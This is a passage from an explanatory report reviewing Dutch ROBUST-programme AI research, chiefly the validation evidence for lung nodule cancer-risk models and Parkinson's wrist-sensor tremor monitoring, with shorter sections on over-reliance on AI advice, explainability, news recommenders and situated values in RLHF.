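### How much data does a lung cancer model need?

MERAI, the Nijmegen lab for lung cancer screening, has the most informative medical results. Screening scans often show nodules, small spots in the lung, but only a few are cancer. A model that estimates a nodule's cancer risk from the scan could spare people unnecessary follow-up.

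MERAI's researchers asked how many examples such a model needs. According to RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, they trained it on 16,077 nodules from a large American screening trial and tested it on scans from a Danish one. With 80% of the training data, the model did as well as with all of it. With 20%, or about 3,200 nodules, it did nearly as well as 11 clinicians. (The article's opening sentence turns "nearly" into "clinician-level accuracy".)

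This is external validation, a test on data from a place that had no part in building the model, and it bears on both accuracy and resilience. Kellie Archer, a biostatistician at Ohio State University who wrote a commentary on the study, warned that 3,200 nodules were enough for this particular model but may not be enough for other lung models. Archer also noted that the data was varied, coming from 33 recruitment sites and 22 scanners from four manufacturers. A hospital with 3,200 nodules from a single scanner would be in a much weaker position. Colin Jacobs, the senior author, expects more scans of common nodules to add little but thinks more examples of rare types would still help.

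In a related study, *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*, Jacobs and others tested an algorithm trained on the same American trial on scans from Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian trials. They compared it with PanCan, an established risk model. RSNA's *AI Estimates Lung Cancer Risk* reports that, with both models set to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year, the algorithm rated 68.1% of the benign cases as low risk and PanCan 47.4%, so the algorithm raised 39.4% fewer false alarms.

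The most convincing part of the test is a comparison of 180 cancers with 360 benign nodules of matching size. Large nodules are more often cancer, so a model can score well just by measuring size. In this comparison, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.79 and PanCan had one of 0.60. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random cancer a higher score than a random benign nodule; random guessing gives 0.5.) The algorithm evidently uses something besides size.

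It's also unclear whether this paper came out of ROBUST. Jacobs and at least two of the other researchers also publish for MERAI, but ICAI's *MERAI Lab* doesn't list the paper among the lab's publications.

That page includes the lab's validation of Sybil, a model that uses a CT scan to predict a person's lung cancer risk for up to six years. MERAI tested whether Sybil can identify people who need screening only every two years. The work is still listed only as a 2024 conference contribution, whereas the study of training data became a journal article.

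A test by another group is a reason to wait for the full results. In *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, researchers applied Sybil to hospital patients, and its AUC for cancer within one year was only 0.666. Many of the scans used a contrast agent, unlike those used to develop Sybil, but excluding the contrast scans raised the AUC only to 0.678. Sybil also underestimated the risk of the nodules it rated lowest. If it did the same in a screening programme, some people with early cancers would wait two years for their next scan. However, hospital patients with persistent nodules differ from people who come for screening, so the result may not apply to screening.

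Like Sybil, lung cancer prediction models often fall short outside the clinics where researchers developed them, according to RSNA's *Lung Cancer Predictive Models*. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) reports on a review that found 91 new models, few of which had been externally validated. MERAI is doing better on external validation than most of its field.

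### From stored scans to patients

In July 2026, the Nijmegen group published the results of LUNA25, an international competition for models that assess nodules between 5 and 15 millimetres. It had given entrants 6,163 nodules from the American trial, 555 of them malignant, and a baseline algorithm. Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026) reports that the best system outscored 62 of 65 radiologists from 23 countries on scans from European trials. At a clinically relevant threshold, it found 12% more cancers than the average radiologist, with 20% fewer false alarms. A German start-up built the winning system. The Nijmegen researchers, several of whom are also MERAI authors, ran the competition, and a fair public test may be more useful to hospitals than another model. Radboudumc doesn't mention ROBUST or any other funder.

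MERAI's study of training data, the European test and LUNA25 are all retrospective, meaning the scans were already archived and the trials had recorded who developed cancer. Retrospective tests are good for comparing models because every model is tested on the same cases and nobody is harmed when one is wrong. They can also show that a model fails on another country's scans before any hospital buys it.

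These results are much weaker evidence that patients would be better off. The 68.1% figure, for example, depends on a threshold low enough to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year, and the researchers could probably find that threshold only because they knew which nodules were cancers. A hospital has to set its threshold beforehand, and some cancers may then score below it. The LUNA25 and European test teams both say that prospective studies, which follow new patients from the scan onward, have to come first. Much will also depend on the radiologists, because if one distrusts a low score and orders the follow-up scan anyway, the patient gains nothing from the better model.

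## Results from studies with people and from use in practice

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and follow a score that is wrong. Researchers in the GENIUS lab have studied when people rely on AI too much. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which 258 people planned trips with help from an AI system. The tasks differed in complexity (how much information people had to handle) and uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcome was). A prognosis differs from a diagnosis largely in its uncertainty, because it is about the future rather than something that is already the case.

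People relied on the AI more when the task was complex and uncertain, but their reliance was less appropriate. (Reliance is appropriate when someone follows good advice and rejects bad advice.) Their trust in the AI didn't change.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health advice from language models, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The distinction comes from older research on computers. It makes it difficult to find out whether an AI system is trustworthy by asking its users. For example, a hospital that only surveyed its doctors about trust could miss a change in how they used the system.

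Each participant in the trip-planning experiment worked under only one set of conditions, so practice on an easy task can't explain how someone handled a hard one. The experiment is weaker evidence about doctors, who have more training and more to lose. Unlike trip planners, doctors can't easily learn when to doubt the system, because they get no immediate feedback on a prediction about the coming months or years. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on predicting Alzheimer's disease, cites Salimzadeh's work for the point about feedback.

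### Do explanations help?

ROBUST treats explainability as one of the two routes to trust, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports that in earlier experiments, explanations made people rely on AI more without making them better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations can therefore increase undeserved trust, which is the opposite of ROBUST's aim. Telling people how uncertain the system was seemed to work better. However, much of this research used tasks with a known right answer, and explanations may help more in tasks without one.

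Doctors may also want different explanations at different times. Another GENIUS paper, by Corti, Oltmans and colleagues (2024), is about how lung clinicians' explanation needs evolve, which its title calls "a moving process". If needs change, a developer who interviews doctors only once, before building anything, will probably build the wrong explanation.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from outside ROBUST, describes an AI system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video. Its developers watched clinicians use prototypes and noted which questions they asked spontaneously. After the clinicians disagreed about one infant, the developers thought of having the system mark the parts of the video with the highest risk. This explanation would let clinicians watch those parts again and judge for themselves.

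Observing a few clinicians closely can reveal needs that no questionnaire would have asked about, but it can't show that an explanation designed to meet those needs improves decisions. Testing that requires an experiment in which the AI is sometimes wrong and the researchers know when.

### News readers and advertisers

*Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) reported that transparency combined with control can make a recommender system more trustworthy, and that the results for transparency alone were weaker. For example, a news site might tell readers that it recommended an article because they had read three others about housing, and also let them ask for less on that topic.

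Little of the earlier research was about news. TAIM, the media lab, addresses this gap in *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* (2024), by Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen.

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), which is not a ROBUST study, found that giving users more control can substantially change which news they see. Users who started with extreme content could get away from it more efficiently, but users who started with milder content could move towards the extremes. A news site could therefore gain its readers' trust by giving them more control and still leave some of them reading more extreme news.

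In another TAIM paper, Zilbershtein, Barile and colleagues (2024) explore what different parties want from explanations of targeted adverts. These wishes could conflict. A viewer may want to know which personal data led to an advert, while an advertiser may not want competitors to learn whom it is targeting. TAIM's partner RTL also has an interest, since it earns money from adverts. Research on preferences can reveal such conflicts, but people can like an explanation and still be wrong about why they saw the advert.

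### Whose values does a language model learn?

The GENIUS paper on human feedback in ICAI's 2024 list is *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, by Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues. The values it deals with are "situated", meaning that they depend on who people are and what situation they are in. The alignment method it examines is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually works like this:

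1. People compare answers from the language model and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Situated values cause problems at every step. A particular group of people compares the answers, and their judgements stand in for those of all users. They normally record which answer they prefer, but not why or for whom. A blunt answer about a patient's chances of survival might suit a doctor but distress the patient. If half the raters have the doctor in mind and half the patient, the reward model learns a compromise that may suit neither. The finished language model then applies what it has learned to people whose circumstances played no part in the comparisons.

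The compromise has some merit, because a model that adapted fully to each user's values would also adapt to bad ones, and developers need some common standard to test it against. A model can also infer part of a user's situation from the conversation. The problem is worst when a user's circumstances matter a lot and aren't evident from the text.

Experiments can measure how much raters disagree, but they can't settle whose values should count. Such disagreement also makes a guarantee harder to write for a language model than for a train plan, because two users may disagree about whether the same answer was respectful, while everyone can agree on whether two trains were in the same place at once.

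### Measuring Parkinson's disease at home

The AI for Parkinson lab studies patients rather than users of AI. Neurologists usually rate a patient's tremor during a short visit, but tremor varies with stress and the timing of medication. A wrist sensor can measure tremor all day if software can distinguish it from other arm movements.

Timmermans, Terranova and colleagues (2025), in *A generalizable and open-source algorithm for real-life monitoring of tremor*, trained such software on data from people's homes. Researchers had filmed 24 people with Parkinson's and 24 without it for at least an hour each, during ordinary activities, and assistants had marked the tremor in the videos. The software takes four steps:

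1. Cut the signal from the gyroscope, which measures how the wrist rotates, into windows of four seconds.
2. Describe the rhythm in each window by the shape of its frequency spectrum, ignoring how strong the movement is. This makes it easier to use the method with other sensors.
3. Estimate from that shape whether the window contains tremor.
4. Keep the window only if its main rhythm has 3 to 7 cycles per second and the arm is not making other movements.

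The researchers tested the software on each person in turn, after training it on all the others. It detected tremor in 61% of the windows that contained it and correctly classified 97% of the windows that did not. It sometimes misclassified brushing teeth and stirring tea as tremor. The researchers chose to miss some tremor to avoid false alarms, because most people spend most of the day without tremor. Even so, the software would detect tremor 3% of the time in someone who never trembled. The team therefore measured the strength of tremor only in patients whose detected tremor took up at least 3.5% of the time their arm was inactive.

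Only eight of the filmed patients had visible tremor, so the 61% is a rough estimate. A larger test used two weeks of data from 517 patients and 50 controls, who wore a watch made by Verily, the lab's partner. To check the software's accuracy on this watch, the researchers judged from the signals which of 7,160 windows from 179 patients contained tremor. The software detected 37% to 58% of the windows with tremor, depending on how the researchers counted doubtful cases, and correctly classified at least 98% of the windows without tremor. This was an external validation with a different device and many more patients. It was less rigorous than the first test, however, because the researchers had no video and had to rely on the same signals as the software.

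Missed windows matter less over a whole week. The share of time with tremor was almost the same in two consecutive weeks, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98 (1 would be perfect agreement). This measure matched the clinical ratings only moderately. Timmermans and colleagues argue that those ratings are snapshots and make a poor gold standard. That is reasonable, but it leaves no firm standard for checking the sensor.

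Parkinson's also reduces how far people swing their arms when they walk. This is hard to measure in daily life, because people put their hands in their pockets or hold a dog's lead. In *Quantifying arm swing in Parkinson’s disease*, Post, van Laarhoven and colleagues (2025) used videos from the same home study to train software that finds stretches of walking and discards those in which the arm is doing something else. They analysed 22 patients, before and after medication, and 24 controls. The typical swing of the more affected arm was larger after medication, by 12 degrees according to the paper's abstract and 14 according to its results section.

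For that arm, the swing was almost the same whether the stretches were chosen by the software or from video. For the other arm after medication, agreement was much lower, at 0.64. The comparison with video could test only the choice of stretches, because the angles came from the sensor in both cases. Patients with worse clinical scores did not have significantly smaller swings, but the study had so few patients that it could easily have missed a link.

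### Is a watch better than a doctor?

A two-year follow-up on tremor made the news in May 2026, in IO+'s *Smartwatch outperforms doctors in spotting Parkinson's changes* (2026). The study itself is more careful. Timmermans, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Daily‐Life, Sensor‐Derived Tremor Measures Are Sensitive to Progression in Early Parkinson's Disease*, compared the watch with yearly tremor scores in 540 people. (IO+ gives 620, which is roughly how many people enrolled before exclusions.) They used the standardised response mean, or SRM:

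SRM = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

A measure has a high standardised response mean (SRM) if most patients change in the same direction and by similar amounts. Among patients who had tremor and took no medication for it, the three sensor measures had SRMs of 0.67 to 1.09 after two years, compared with 0.21 to 0.41 for the clinical scores.

This could matter a lot for trials of drugs that might slow the disease. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the SRM, so doubling the SRM would cut the number to about a quarter if the drug slowed the change in both measures by the same proportion.

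A high SRM doesn't show that the watch is more accurate than a doctor, because nobody knew how much each patient's tremor had really changed. The unmedicated group with tremor was also small, with 47 people at the start, and it shrank as some began treatment. After one year, the share of time with tremor had a significantly higher SRM than all three clinical scores, but after two years its SRM was significantly higher than only one.

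In patients on medication, the time spent trembling fell slightly over the two years, partly because doctors had raised their doses. The decrease did not mean that the disease was getting better. A drug trial using this measure would have to track patients' other medication.

Changes in the sensor measures correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.19) with changes in how bad patients said their tremor was. The clinical ratings correlated no more strongly, and the researchers suspect that the yearly patient score is too insensitive. It is still unclear how large a change on the watch must be to matter to a patient.

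### What has reached daily use?

The Parkinson software is probably the closest to use in practice. Both methods are part of a free toolbox, and *ParaDigMa* (Post, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that several clinical trials use it for exploratory endpoints, which are extra measurements that don't decide whether a treatment has worked. One of these trials tests exercise, and another a drug against the misfolding of a protein. This use is in research, not yet in care, and Timmermans and colleagues leave the question of whether monitoring at home improves patients' lives to future studies.

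ROBUST deserves only part of the credit, because the Michael J. Fox Foundation and two other NWO grants paid for the toolbox's first release, and both patient studies behind it are older than the programme. The lab's name is on the public code for the two-year study. One of that study's authors works for Verily and owns shares in it, but the software is open and also works with other companies' sensors, so researchers don't have to use Verily's watch.

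RAIL, a ROBUST lab, is clearly involved in work on train scheduling, but the benefit is still prospective. ICAI's *Less Delays Through the Smart Use of AI* (2026) presents the lab's work as transforming train scheduling. It also says that a schedule for a complex hub "currently" takes the railway company NS and the track manager ProRail two days of work, which suggests that planners were still using the old method in July 2026. The two days would be a useful baseline for a study that timed planners with and without the new tools and counted the subsequent delays.

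One project in ICAI's *RAIL Lab* is about how human planners and automated tools can work together. Because planning a railway hub is both complex and uncertain, the trip-planning experiment suggests that planners may rely on the tool most when they most need to check it.

On AI in hospitals, ICAI's *Translating AI Research into Clinical Reality* (2026) announced the launch of IMAGINE, the first "ICAI Unit", in July 2026. IMAGINE isn't one of the seventeen ROBUST labs, and its launch doesn't show that care has improved. ICAI introduced the new format because it sees a growing need to turn research results into AI that organisations can adopt. The ROBUST labs' "twin-win" already promised solutions tested in practice, so ICAI seems to have concluded that testing a solution with a partner is often not enough to get it used.

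ROBUST planned six AI clinics for smaller firms, probably the "SME data labs" from De Rijke's interview under a new name. Erasmus University Rotterdam announced that the province of South Holland would get one of them, with teams of students working on firms' AI problems. TU Delft counted the clinics separately from its three new labs, so they belong to the programme rather than to a particular lab. Erasmus expected the clinics to boost the regional economy and the firms' AI expertise, but gave no target for either. A fair test would be to check after a year whether the firms still used what the students had built, and to compare them with similar firms that had applied but not got a team.
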